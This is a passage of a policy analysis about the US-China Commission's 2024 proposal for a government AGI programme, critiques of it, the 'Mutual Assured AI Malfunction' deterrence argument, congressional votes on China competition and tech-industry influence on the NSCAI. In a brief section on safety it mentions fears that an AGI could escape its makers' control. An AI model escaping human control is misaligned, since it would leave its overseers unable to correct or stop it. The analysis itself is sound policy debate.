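Kuiken spent more than a decade on the Senate Armed Services Committee staff, then became national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, who appointed him to the commission. The USCC's *Michael Kuiken* page credits him with the legislative strategy behind the CHIPS and Science Act. He told Axios that when he "put this idea on the table", he said the other commissioners should assume that China could surprise them at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than they had thought.

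The commission's public hearings explain little about the proposal. The commissioners heard 59 witnesses at six hearings in 2024, none of which was about AGI. The staff based the report's technology chapter partly on the first hearing, held in February and transcribed in the USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). Its three panels covered Chinese information technology in the United States, the Chinese military's use of AI and quantum technology, and commercial uses of new technologies. The nine witnesses came from think tanks, a law firm, a security company, a defence software firm and a commission on biotechnology, and none worked for a company trying to build AGI. The witness on commercial AI, Ngor Luong, who later wrote *Two Loops*, discussed investment, Chinese institutions and regulation, according to the opening of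 her testimony on the website of CSET, her employer at the time. Kuiken is not among the seven commissioners listed in the transcript.

Jacob Helberg, who co-chaired the hearing, came closest to the later proposal in his opening statement. He described AI as "a factory for intelligence" that could solve any puzzle, though he did not use the term AGI. He said that "technology dominance should be our north star" and argued that parity with China would amount to losing, because China has about four times as many people as the United States. If its workers became as productive as Americans, China could have four times the output and perhaps four times the military.

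If parity means defeat, no lead is safe enough for the United States to stop racing. But Helberg's calculation depends on the productivity of the whole Chinese economy, including farms, shops and local governments. Output per person in China was about a sixth of the American figure in 2024, and a Chinese company could match the best American AI model without closing much of that gap.

Many people in Washington would have connected the proposal with *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He calculated that the computing power behind the leading models was growing a little over threefold a year and that better algorithms were multiplying its effect by about the same factor, so effective computing power was growing about tenfold a year, or ten-thousandfold in four years. He argued that growth on that scale had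 taken OpenAI's models from the level of a young child to that of a bright school pupil, so another such jump could produce AGI by 2027. Companies could then set millions of copies to work on AI research and reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, within about another year.

Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would not let a start-up control such powerful AI, and that by 2027 or 2028 it would take charge of an effort like the Manhattan Project. He considered it essential to beat China, and thought a comfortable lead would give American researchers time to work on safety. He also thought the companies' security was so poor that they were close to handing their secrets to Beijing.

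The commissioners' proposal has the same rival, prize and wartime model as Aschenbrenner's essay, but leaves out the secure facilities he wanted and his reason for wanting a margin of time. How far the essay influenced them is uncertain. Kuiken did not mention it when Axios asked about the proposal, and the idea was available elsewhere. SCSP's *Artificial Intelligence* page states that AGI could arrive as soon as 2025 to 2027, and Kuiken is an adviser to the organisation. The timing is circumstantial evidence of influence, since the essay came out after the February hearing and four months before the commission finished its research on 11 October.

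Helberg, then a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, defended the proposal in public. Palantir, a software company with large government contracts, could have expected business from such a programme. "China is racing towards AGI," Helberg said on the day of publication, according to Tong's Reuters report, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. As an example of what government and companies might do together, he suggested faster permits for data centers, because electricity was holding back the training of large models. Biden had ordered work on the same problem the month before, without creating a programme like the Manhattan Project.

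### What the same report found about China

The commission's staff had examined China's position in detail. Their findings in the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter that contains the recommendation, mostly favour the United States:

| Ingredient | Finding |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The United States and its partners led; Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the best logic chips |
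| Computing power | The United States led; three American companies had 67% of the world cloud market, against about 8% for China's largest three |
| AI models | The United States led; Alibaba's chairman put Chinese firms at least two years behind |
| Data | Each country had some advantages |
| Elite researchers | 57% worked in the United States and 12% in China in 2022 |

The staff also wrote that China was unlikely to catch up on its own in making high-end AI chips at scale, at least with current technology. They said censorship could hold back its models. Companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers were politically safe. Chinese developers relied heavily on models that American companies had released openly.

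Some findings were more worrying. Since 2019, the share of elite researchers working in China had risen from under 3%, while the share working in the United States had fallen from 65%. By June 2024, two Chinese models had matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on some measures, although GPT-4 was by then more than a year old. Chinese companies were renting restricted Nvidia chips through cloud services abroad, and no comprehensive American rule prevented this.

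A commissioner could reasonably conclude from this that the American lead was real but shrinking. That would justify closing the cloud loophole, protecting research and admitting more foreign scientists. It would less clearly justify a crash programme, since American companies already had better chips, more computing power and better models than their Chinese rivals. The commissioners did not explain in their recommendation what those companies were failing to do that a government programme would do.

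### The case against, and the replies

Critics objected within hours that the commission had given no evidence that China was racing to build AGI. They found only a handful of references to AGI in the report's nearly 800 pages, all in passages recommending the American programme. The staff had described Chinese plans to lead the world in AI, spread it through industry and use it in war. A government can want all of that without trying to build a machine that outperforms people at everything. Helberg's remark to Reuters went well beyond what the commission had published.

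One reply was that the critics had little evidence either. They had cited the Chinese State Council's 2017 plan, which reveals little about what Chinese leaders privately wanted seven years later. That is fair, and nobody should have been confident about China's aims from public documents. But the commissioners were asking for a national programme, so it was up to them to supply the evidence. They also had a professional staff and classified briefings, which put them in a much better position than their critics to find it.

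The commissioners may have had secret evidence, since the commission puts some of its findings in a classified annex. Kuiken's account makes this less likely, because he probably would not have needed to tell his colleagues to act without waiting for the intelligence agencies if he had seen intelligence that China was racing to AGI. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, an interview about the following year's report, another commissioner, Leland Miller, says the staff often tell commissioners that they cannot base a claim on the evidence. The AGI recommendation avoids this problem because it makes no claim about China.

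Kuiken relied instead on caution. In January 2025 DeepSeek surprised many people in Washington by releasing R1, a model that was close to the best American ones and had cost far less to develop. When Axios asked Kuiken whether this had made him feel more urgency, he said he had expected such surprises all along. In May, according to The Washington Times, he said of the Chinese that "their best is behind the curtain" and that Americans should always assume so.

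DeepSeek's success supports part of this, because outsiders had underestimated a Chinese company. But anyone who always assumes that China is hiding something better will recommend a race even when the evidence suggests that China is far behind. The assumption is useful for planning against a nasty surprise, but it sets no limit on how much to spend.

The commissioners' definition of AGI also contradicts itself. A system that is "as good as" people at every task would meet the first half but fail the second, which requires the system to surpass the best human minds. This would matter in a contract, because officials need a test for when a supplier has delivered. OpenAI might claim success with a model that works as well as a competent office worker, while the government waited for one that could outdo every physicist. The commission's staff had not resolved the problem by 2026, when Luong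 repeated the definition unchanged.

Critics also found factual mistakes. The staff referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed; ChatGPT first ran on GPT-3.5. They called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model", and wrote that AI models "transmit algorithms" into text and images. They also added up 33, 28 and 22 groups of Chinese data centers abroad and got 81 instead of 83. Defenders of the report replied, correctly, that these mistakes have no bearing on whether AGI would be dangerous in Chinese hands. But the mistakes do suggest that nobody with a working knowledge of AI had read the chapter closely before the commissioners approved it, which is a poor sign in a report whose main proposal depended on a technical forecast.

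The commissioners gave some attention to safety, though they were charged with ignoring it. The technology chapter has a page on the talks between Washington and Beijing about AI risk. The staff reported warnings from experts in both countries that AI could push commanders into hasty decisions in a crisis, and that each side might corrupt the other's data. The staff also criticised China for not responding publicly to an American call to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Xi agreed to that principle in Lima three days before the report came out, too late for the staff to include it.

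The charge is correct about the recommendation itself. Critics who searched all 32 recommendations found nothing on AI safety, evaluation or alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend). The commissioners did not ask for tests before the government used an AGI, protection against its theft, or a plan in case its makers could not control it. Biden's memorandum had dealt with testing and theft, though it had loopholes.

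Axios asked Kuiken about the fear of losing control of AGI. He replied that most people would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government, and said, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." He acknowledged risks and said the country would have to confront them along the way. His answer addresses which government should own an AGI, but people who worry about losing control doubt that any owner could make it obey. Being built in a democracy would not make a system that escaped control any safer. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, told Axios that the Trump administration was not "completely allergic to regulations" and that complacency about China worried him more.

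### Does a wartime project fit?

Kuiken's main argument, made at a hearing on the report, was that if China got to AGI first, the United States would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage" (The Washington Times, 2024). The NSCAI had also argued in 2021 that AI gave first movers large advantages, and had offered no more evidence than Kuiken did.

The history of the bomb does not support the word "perpetual". The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested its own atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. China tested one in 1964, as the USCC's staff noted. AGI could be different if it improved itself so quickly that nobody could catch up, as Aschenbrenner expected. But the proposal then depends on a disputed forecast of how fast AI would advance after AGI, and the commissioners neither made that forecast nor cited anyone who had.

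Critics also asked why the commissioners had chosen the Manhattan Project, which built a weapon in secret, over the Apollo moon programme, which was a public achievement. Kuiken compared his idea to both and said that both had relied on contracts with industry. DuPont did build and run the reactors that made plutonium for the bomb under contract, but the Army directed the work, the government owned the plants, and no contractor could sell what it made to anyone else. AI companies in 2024 had hundreds of millions of customers, many of them abroad, and competed with one another for staff. Only giving these companies contracts would have fallen far short of a Manhattan Project, and taking control of their work would have required far more than the two measures the commissioners listed.

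When people warned that the proposal would set off an arms race, Kuiken answered that one was already under way. That may be true of the companies, but a declared national programme could still affect how the Chinese government responded.

In March 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former NSCAI chairman who had done much to spread the idea of a race, published the best-known argument on that point with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI on the ground that rivals would try to stop it. A country close to superintelligence might soon be able to dominate all the others, or might lose control of what it had built. Either prospect would give China a strong reason to act before the project succeeded.

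China would also have the means. It could start with spying, move on to cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and bomb the data centers as a last resort. Large data centers are hard to hide from satellites and hard to defend. Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang called the resulting stand-off "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. They thought something like it already existed and that governments should make it more stable, for instance by agreeing on which actions would provoke a response and by building data centers away from cities.

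All three wanted the United States to keep competing. They recommended making more AI chips at home, using AI in the armed forces and keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and hostile states. But they opposed a bid for a monopoly on superintelligence. Schmidt had told Congress in 2020 that he wanted America to win, so his signature made it harder to dismiss the argument as coming from people who had always disliked competition with China.

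The comparison with nuclear deterrence has weaknesses. A government knows when a nuclear missile has hit it, but it may not know that a rival's researchers have found a better algorithm, so it could strike too early or too late. Companies can also spread training across several sites. And a threat to bomb data centers could start the war it was meant to prevent.

Another difficulty with using the argument against the USCC's proposal is that it applies to private companies too. If China would sabotage a government programme for approaching superintelligence, it should have the same motive to sabotage OpenAI or Google for doing so on their own. A national programme would add an official statement that the United States meant to reach superintelligence first, and would remove any doubt that the government backed the effort. That would be a good reason for caution, but a weaker one than Schmidt,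 Hendrycks and Wang suggested.

### What became of the proposal

Congress did not create the programme or order the DX rating, but it acted on several of the commission's other proposals. In July 2025 it voted to end the duty-free treatment of parcels worth under $800, which had been second on the commission's list, and that December it passed limits on American investment in Chinese technology. Congress could enact both measures by changing a rule, and members had been debating them for years. On AGI, Congress went no further than requiring the Pentagon, in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, to set up a committee on the future of AI, including AGI, and to report by January 2027.

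The commissioners' priorities had also changed by November 2025, when their top recommendation was a new federal body for economic statecraft that would bring together work such as sanctions and export controls, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. They still wanted Congress to help the country stay ahead in AI, but Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) describes an effort built around quantum technology. Kuiken told ChinaTalk that the commission's job was to look at problems on or beyond the horizon while Congress dealt with "the alligators closest to the boat". That role, along with the fact that commissioners do not have to fund their ideas or defend them to voters, helps explain how an AGI project could top the list one year and lose its place the next.

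A week after the 2025 report, on 24 November, Trump signed an executive order for a programme that he also compared to the Manhattan Project. Under the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department is to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories with AI models, and to use them for research on subjects such as nuclear fusion, new materials and medicines. Some of those laboratories, including Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, began as parts of the original Manhattan Project, so the comparison has some basis in history. In substance the programme is quite different from what the USCC had wanted:

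| | USCC proposal (2024) | Genesis Mission (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Acquire AGI | Use AI to speed up scientific research |
| Legal force | Advice to Congress | Presidential order, dependent on funds from Congress |
| In charge | Not specified | Energy Department |
| Role of companies | Build AGI under multiyear contracts | Supply models, chips and computing to the laboratories |
| Priority over other orders | DX rating | None |
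| First test of success | None | A working demonstration on one scientific problem within 270 days |

Trump opened the order by saying that America was in a race for global technology dominance in AI, language similar to the commission's. But officials can check whether the Energy Department has met its deadline, and the laboratories can do useful work even if nobody ever builds AGI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia were among 24 organisations that signed agreements in December 2025 to take part, but they continued to develop their own frontier models separately.

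In March 2026 the USCC's own research paper, *Two Loops*, raised doubts about whether China was in the contest that the commissioners had described. Luong distinguished AGI from the Chinese government's term, which she translated as "general AI" but which is often translated as "artificial general intelligence". She wrote that the Chinese term refers to broadly capable systems, and that policy on them focuses on practical goals such as making factories more productive. She described a Chinese theory that AI leadership comes through constant use and improvement, "not through a single breakthrough model". Chinese companies release their models openly and charge little for them, so more factories use them and produce data that competitors cannot easily obtain. Luong left open whether Beijing preferred this approach or had adopted it because China was short of chips.

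If she is right, the United States could get to AGI first and still fall behind in robotics and manufacturing. Kuiken had shifted in the same direction by August. *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an unfriendly article from the Shanghai news site 观察者网, reports that he told Reuters a national data strategy was the commission's most important recommendation.

When the USCC published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November, Schriver was chair and Kuiken vice chair. Two of the report's ten chapters deal with data and China's efforts to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models. The main AI proposals listed in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) are defensive. The commissioners wanted independent security checks on Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, before Americans use them in critical infrastructure or with sensitive personal data. They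 also wanted exporters of advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales would not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needed.

Two days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report with similar priorities. Its investigators found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy, and that much of China's apparent progress came from capabilities extracted from American models. Developers can extract capabilities by training their own model on a stronger model's answers. This second finding weakens the case Kuiken made in 2024 for reaching AGI first, because Chinese companies could learn from an American AGI as soon as its owners let customers use it.

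## How far did the two parties agree, and who carried the idea between them?

Members of an advisory commission can agree more easily than members of Congress, who have to vote on proposals and find the money for them. Between 2021 and 2023, they voted on three measures that the sponsors justified by competition with China. Hardly anyone in either party denied that China was a rival, but members agreed much less about how much to spend, how far to regulate AI companies and whether to keep talking to Beijing.

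### How Congress voted

The Senate passed the U.S. Innovation and Competition Act on 8 June 2021, three months after the NSCAI's final report. The bill began a year earlier as a plan by Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, to spend about $100 billion on regional technology hubs and a new technology directorate at the National Science Foundation. *Senate Passes Massive Tech, Trade Bill Aimed At China* (Kragie, 2021) reports that senators cut the directorate's money to less than $30 billion and added chip subsidies, tariff relief and help for telecommunications. Most of the $200 billion total was only permission to spend, so Congress would have had to vote again to provide the money.

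The House passed its own version, and in July 2022 the two chambers agreed on the narrower CHIPS and Science Act. It provided $52 billion for the chip industry, including the $39 billion for factories, and a 25% tax credit for investment in chip plants. In January 2023 the House created a select committee to investigate the Chinese Communist Party and its competition with the United States.

| Vote | Democrats | Republicans |
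|---|---|---|
| Senate, Innovation and Competition Act, 8 June 2021 | 49–1 | 19–31 |
| Senate, CHIPS and Science Act, 27 July 2022 | 47–1 | 17–32 |
| House, CHIPS and Science Act, 28 July 2022 | 219–0, one "present" | 24–187 |
| House, select committee on China, 10 January 2023 | 146–65 | 219–0 |

The Democratic figures for the Senate include the independents who caucus with the party. One of them, Bernie Sanders of Vermont, cast the only no vote in those figures in both 2021 and 2022.

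Both Senate leaders talked about beating China. Schumer said in 2021 that "whoever wins the race to the technologies of the future" would lead the world economy, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, told the Senate that all 100 senators wanted an America that could "outcompete China", as the Congressional Record shows. He voted for the bill, but most of his party did not.

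The House vote on the CHIPS Act may understate Republican support for the policy, because many Republicans were angry about a separate bill. Just after the Senate passed the Act, Schumer and Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, revived a climate and health spending bill that Republicans thought they had stopped. Most House Republicans then opposed the chip bill in protest, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia delegation splits on party lines as House passes computer chip funding* (2022). One of them, Buddy Carter of Georgia, had championed earlier versions. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma supported the research programmes but told the House he was "disgusted" and would vote no, as Freking reported for the Associated Press. John Cornyn, a Texas senator who had steered the chip subsidies through and voted for them, called the Democrats' move a "declaration of political warfare",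 according to the American Institute of Physics.

Anger explains only part of the result. More than a year earlier, the Republican Study Committee (2021), the main group of House conservatives, had told its members that the Senate bill lacked "real teeth" and might even help China. Murray, Siegel and colleagues (2022) reported in *24 House Republicans break with leadership, vote with Democrats* that Republicans also objected to "corporate welfare" that year.

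Six months later, with a new majority in the House, every Republican who voted and more than two-thirds of the Democrats supported the select committee on China. That was a real sign of agreement, because on the same day every Democrat who voted opposed another new Republican committee, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Tuesday, January 10th, 2023* (2023). But the vote did not commit them to much, because the select committee could investigate and make recommendations but had no power to act on bills.

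In the debate, Speaker Kevin McCarthy claimed a "bipartisan consensus that the era of trusting Communist China is over". The Congressional Record's *Select Committee on the Strategic Competition* (2023) records the reservations of Jim McGovern, a Massachusetts Democrat who voted yes. He feared the committee would encourage hatred of Asian Americans and look only for military solutions. He also thought a focus on China alone was "neither analytically sound nor effective", because the United States faced technological and security challenges from many parts of the world.

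None of these votes was specifically about AI. The 2021 bill came closest, but last-minute changes cut its planned spending on AI and quantum computing, according to *Fixing Shortcomings in the Senate’s Endless Frontier Legislation* (2021), a brief from the hawkish think tank FDD. A member could have supported all three measures because car factories were short of chips, or for the sake of jobs in Ohio, without any view on who would build the best AI.

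### Two joint texts on AI

Two documents from 2024 are better evidence of how far the parties agreed on AI. In May, Schumer and Young published a policy "roadmap", *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican. As the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, the four senators had held nine private forums with more than 150 experts. They urged Congress to reach "as soon as possible" the spending level that the NSCAI had proposed, at least $32 billion a year for AI outside defence. They credited the number to the commission and suggested emergency funding to close the gap.

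The government invested $2.9 billion in AI research in 2023, about one-eleventh of the target. Congress did not provide the emergency money in 2024, so the target was not met, even though a commission had worked it out in 2021 and senators from both parties had endorsed it.

In a passage on driverless vehicles, the senators wrote that competitors such as the Chinese Communist Party "continue to race ahead". They also asked committees to consider banning AI for "social scoring", and contrasted American freedom with the Chinese party's "widespread use" of it. The example was poor because China had court blacklists and local pilot schemes, but no national system that used AI to give every citizen a score. The roadmap shows how an exaggerated claim about China could enter a bipartisan text when no one had a reason to challenge it.

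The House task force on AI had 12 members from each party and was led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. In December 2024 it published a 273-page report with 66 findings and 85 recommendations. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) lists the report's topics, from farming to copyright, and notes that the members wrote at length about China. They worried that China had overtaken the United States in AI patent applications, journal articles and citations, and that the Chinese government had lower standards for using AI as a weapon.

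In 2024, as in 2016, counts of papers and patents were a poor guide to who had the best AI systems. Still, members of both parties signed the report and shared the aim of keeping America in the lead. They agreed partly by putting off the hardest questions. They proposed a study of whether federal law should override state AI laws, made no recommendations for legislation on AI and copyright, and left open whether to restrict models whose weights anyone can download. With those questions deferred, the report fit an earlier description of AI by Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, as "a bright spot of good faith cooperation between the parties".

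### Where the parties differed

**Industrial subsidies.** Sullivan blamed the decline of American chipmaking partly on a "reflexive and bipartisan allergy" to industrial policy. By 2021 most Democrats no longer had that aversion, while Republicans were divided. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Endless Frontier Act Is Deeply Flawed*, Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, agreed that the country had to compete with China but objected that the Senate bill amounted to trying to beat China at its own game. Some Republicans who accepted subsidies wanted stricter conditions. Rob Portman of Ohio protested in 2022 that negotiators had dropped rules to protect research from foreign theft, but he still voted for the bill.

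Sanders objected from the left. He wanted the government to receive shares in the companies it subsidised, so that taxpayers would get a return. In August 2025 the Trump administration did something very similar when it exchanged grants promised to Intel for a stake of about 10%.

**Skilled immigration.** The NSCAI had called for more foreign scientists, and Sullivan told the commission in 2021 that about nine in ten foreign students who earned AI doctorates in the United States took jobs there. The House Democrats' 2022 version of the innovation bill, which only one Republican supported, exempted foreigners with science doctorates from the annual limits on green cards. Senate Republicans objected, and negotiators left the exemption out of the final bill. Two years later the Senate roadmap only encouraged committees to "consider legislation" on skilled workers. Immigration also divided Republicans.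 In December 2024 Trump's allies in the technology industry quarrelled publicly with his nationalist supporters over visas for engineers.

The disagreement over admitting more foreign researchers was a setback for anyone who believed in the race, because admitting them would have cost the government very little and used an advantage that China could not easily match.

**Civil rights and regulation.** Members already differed at the House hearing on the NSCAI's report in March 2021. Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, feared America's adversaries would "win the race to develop and deploy AI", but he also wanted strong oversight to protect civil liberties. Glenn Grothman, a Wisconsin Republican, shared his concern for privacy but thought the purpose of AI in civilian government was to make government smaller, according to the House transcript.

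The joint texts of 2024 mostly obscure these differences with careful wording. The Senate roadmap says that AI should not violate laws against discrimination, then acknowledges that "some have concerns" about unequal effects on different groups. The House task force made firmer recommendations, including that people be involved in important decisions and that regulators have enough expertise to handle AI's risks in their fields.

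The parties were much further apart on Biden's Executive Order 14110, which the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal. JD Vance, the vice president-elect, warned that "overregulation" would reduce competition and make innovation harder. Biden's officials argued that safeguards would speed up adoption. Both sides said they wanted America to lead, but this shared goal did not resolve their disagreement over how much to regulate.

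Biden's officials thought they could compete with China and also talk with it about AI's dangers. Many Republicans were suspicious of such talks. In *Foreign Affairs* in April 2024, Matt Pottinger, who had been Trump's deputy national security adviser, and Mike Gallagher, the first chairman of the House select committee on China, argued that Biden was trying to manage the competition when he should have been trying to win it. Two years later Trump opened his own AI dialogue with China, so the disagreement probably depended partly on who was president.

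Sanders was the clearest critic of the framing itself. In *Don't Start Another Cold War* (June 2021), he objected to a "fast-growing consensus" that treated relations with China as a zero-sum struggle. He condemned the Chinese government's repression and theft of technology. But he pointed out that the leaders of both parties had been just as sure in 2000 that trade would make China more liberal. He added that national unity after the attacks of September 2001 had helped produce two decades of war at a cost of $6 trillion. He wanted the two countries to work together on climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons.

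The Liberal Patriot's *The phantom menace of a "new Cold War" with China* questions Sanders's assumption that the two governments have clear common interests in solving such problems. His history shows that agreement between the parties is poor evidence that a policy is right, particularly when few members have a reason to test it, but it does not prove that the new consensus was mistaken.

Republican critics seldom went as far as Sanders. Lee and the Republican Study Committee accepted that the United States was in a contest with China but disputed how to compete. Some of the 65 Democrats who voted against the select committee probably rejected that framing and others distrusted a committee under Republican control, but the vote doesn't show how many had each reason.

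### From the commission to the White House

A few people link the NSCAI to the later documents. Sullivan addressed the commission's technology summit in Washington on 13 July 2021, where the secretaries of defense and commerce also appeared. According to the White House text, he praised the Senate's innovation bill and said that export controls had to be ready for "intense technology competition". He added that "quieter initiatives" with allies on export controls would "pick up the pace in the months ahead". Fourteen months later, at an SCSP conference, he announced the policy of keeping the largest possible lead.

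The NSCAI closed in October 2021. Schmidt, its vice chair Robert Work and its executive director Ylli Bajraktari then set up SCSP with money from a fund belonging to Schmidt and his wife, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that had sued the commission. SCSP kept much of the commission's leadership and subject matter, but had neither an official mandate nor an official's duty to disclose. Schmidt still chaired SCSP when it held a large AI exhibition in Washington in June 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *Big AI isn't just lobbying Washington—it's joining it*).

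Members of both parties attended SCSP's events. Gallagher spoke by video at its summit in September 2023, while he chaired the select committee. He said he was "always impressed" by the group's work and called for "technological and moral leadership" in AI (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2023). He left Congress the following spring and joined Palantir, where Jacob Helberg of the USCC was also working.

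Several people went from the NSCAI into the Biden administration:

- **Jason Matheny**, a commissioner, took three White House posts in technology and security in 2021, according to CSET, the research centre he had founded at Georgetown University.
- **Chris McGuire**, a director of research at the commission, moved to the White House science office and then to the National Security Council. From 2022 to 2024 he coordinated policy on AI, chips and technology competition with China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Chris McGuire*.
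- **Tess deBlanc-Knowles**, also a director of research, joined the White House and led the 2023 update of the national AI research plan, which the Obama administration had first published in 2016, according to the Atlantic Council.

McGuire is the most direct link between the commission and the October 2022 controls, which the Council on Foreign Relations credits him with helping to craft. When he later calculated how far Huawei had fallen behind, he was judging a policy he had helped to write.

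Michael Kuiken, the SCSP adviser behind the AGI proposal, is another link. The USCC says he also played a key role in setting up the Senate's AI forums. By 2026 he sat on an advisory council at Anthropic, one of the companies building frontier models. There is no sign that he held that position when he made his proposal in 2024.

Besides the idea itself, these people brought knowledge of how export licences worked, which machines mattered and whom to call in Congress. But they did not promote one fixed policy as they moved between jobs. The NSCAI had proposed staying two generations ahead in chips, and its former staff then served an administration that dropped that limit. The commissioners had not asked for a national project to build AGI either. The idea could also spread without any of these people. Trump's officials had restricted Huawei and SMIC before the NSCAI finished its final report.

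### Who stood to gain

The secretaries of defense and commerce and the senior members of six congressional committees chose the 15 NSCAI commissioners. They included Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; Eric Horvitz, the head of Microsoft's research laboratories; and Andrew Moore, the head of AI at Google's cloud business. All four companies sold cloud computing, and the commissioners advised the Pentagon to use much more of it.

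In December 2022 the Pentagon gave the same four companies a share in a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. The award was less suspect than it looks, because the Pentagon had been trying to buy a common cloud since 2017, before Congress created the commission, and very few American companies were large enough to supply one.

In their first year the commissioners received more than 100 briefings and held dozens of meetings, all closed to the public. EPIC asked for their records and for access to the meetings, and sued in September 2019 when it got neither. The government argued that the commission did not have to follow the usual laws on openness. In December 2019 Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that it was a federal agency and had to release records on request. In June 2020 he ruled in *EPIC v. AI Commission* (2020) that it also had to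 hold its meetings in public.

The commission released thousands of pages, including a 38-page ethics form that Schmidt filed and emails from Schmidt, Catz, Jassy, Horvitz and Moore. According to EPIC, one internal report on China described the "draconian" results of its surveillance but also called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI. The phrase is embarrassing for a body that later presented the contest with China as one of values, though describing a market for surveillance does not mean endorsing it.

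EPIC's summary of the releases describes no message in which a commissioner shaped a recommendation to benefit an employer, though EPIC would have had every reason to publicise one. Its stronger complaint was about the final report, in which the commissioners asked for audits and more oversight but did not propose that Congress set binding limits on AI. Companies that sell AI would have welcomed this, but so would officials who wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly.

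Schmidt's interests were wider than those of any one company. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, set them out in 2023 in *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*. Schumer said in 2019 that he had "received input" from Schmidt on the plan that became the Senate bill, and Schmidt had given more than $3 million to a political committee that supports Senate Democrats. In July 2021 Schmidt told Nikkei Asia that the NSCAI had "played a big role" in getting the bill through the Senate. A year later he defended it in a letter to the Wall Street Journal that did not mention his investments.

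Schmidt's family foundation held shares in Nvidia, Micron and TSMC, among other chip companies. Micron and TSMC later won grants of more than $6 billion each under the CHIPS Act. A foundation has to spend its gains on charitable purposes, so these holdings are weak evidence of a personal motive. He also chaired a private company, Steel Perlot, which joined a $4 million investment in a chip start-up less than three weeks after Biden signed the act.

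The group also examined America's Frontier Fund, a non-profit investment fund with close ties to Schmidt. Gilman Louie, an NSCAI commissioner, became its president. In the summer of 2021, before the commission closed, he discussed the planned fund with McGuire, by then at the White House science office. The fund hoped for federal contracts and spent at least $140,000 on lobbyists in 2022. It said it had not lobbied for the CHIPS Act and had neither sought nor received money under it. A spokesperson for Schmidt said Schmidt had volunteered his time under presidents of both parties and made every disclosure the law required.

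In 2019, while Schmidt was warning about China as the commission's chairman, his foundation put $17 million into an investment that the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry* lists among his ties to the Chinese AI industry. Someone who wanted only to profit from hostility between the two countries would have invested differently. More likely, he had so much money in technology everywhere that nearly any AI policy would have affected some of it.

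### China as an argument against antitrust

Large technology companies also used the race to argue that the government should not break them up. In April 2018 a news photographer photographed the notes that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had brought to a Senate hearing. If senators suggested breaking up the company, he planned to reply that American technology firms were a key asset for the country and that a break-up would strengthen Chinese ones.

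In September 2021 twelve former national security officials, who had served presidents of both parties, made the same argument. They asked House leaders to delay a set of antitrust bills in case the bills helped China. Politico reported that all twelve had ties to large technology companies or to organisations those companies funded. Neither chamber held a final vote on the most important of the bills, though the companies fought them with many other arguments too.

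The argument is right that a large company can afford the chips and researchers that a frontier model requires. But a dominant company may also buy up or drive out the start-ups that would have made the next advance. Sullivan took that view in his 2021 speech to the NSCAI, whose members included executives of four of the largest technology companies. He said that American leadership had to rest "on competition, not on concentration", and recommended closer scrutiny of mergers on national security grounds. In that year's innovation bill, senators raised the fees on very large mergers to pay for more antitrust enforcement.

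The China argument did not protect the companies in court, either. Trump's Justice Department sued Google in 2020, Biden's continued the case, and in 2024 a judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. Politicians could say they were helping America compete whether they wanted to restrain big companies or leave them alone.

### How much influence?

The usual reply to complaints about the NSCAI is that most people who understand advanced AI work, or have worked, in the industry. This is largely true. By 2018 a few companies had the biggest computers and many of the best researchers, and a commission without them would have known less about its subject. Langevin acknowledged at the 2021 hearing that many commissioners came from the technology sector, and added that AI research had begun in government defence laboratories.

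But Congress could have drawn on industry's expertise without appointing chief executives to the commission. It could have heard from them as witnesses and kept the seats for academics, engineers and retired officials, several of whom did serve. It could also have chosen more people who doubted that speed was the main problem, because a commission whose members disclose all their shares can still have too narrow a range of opinion.

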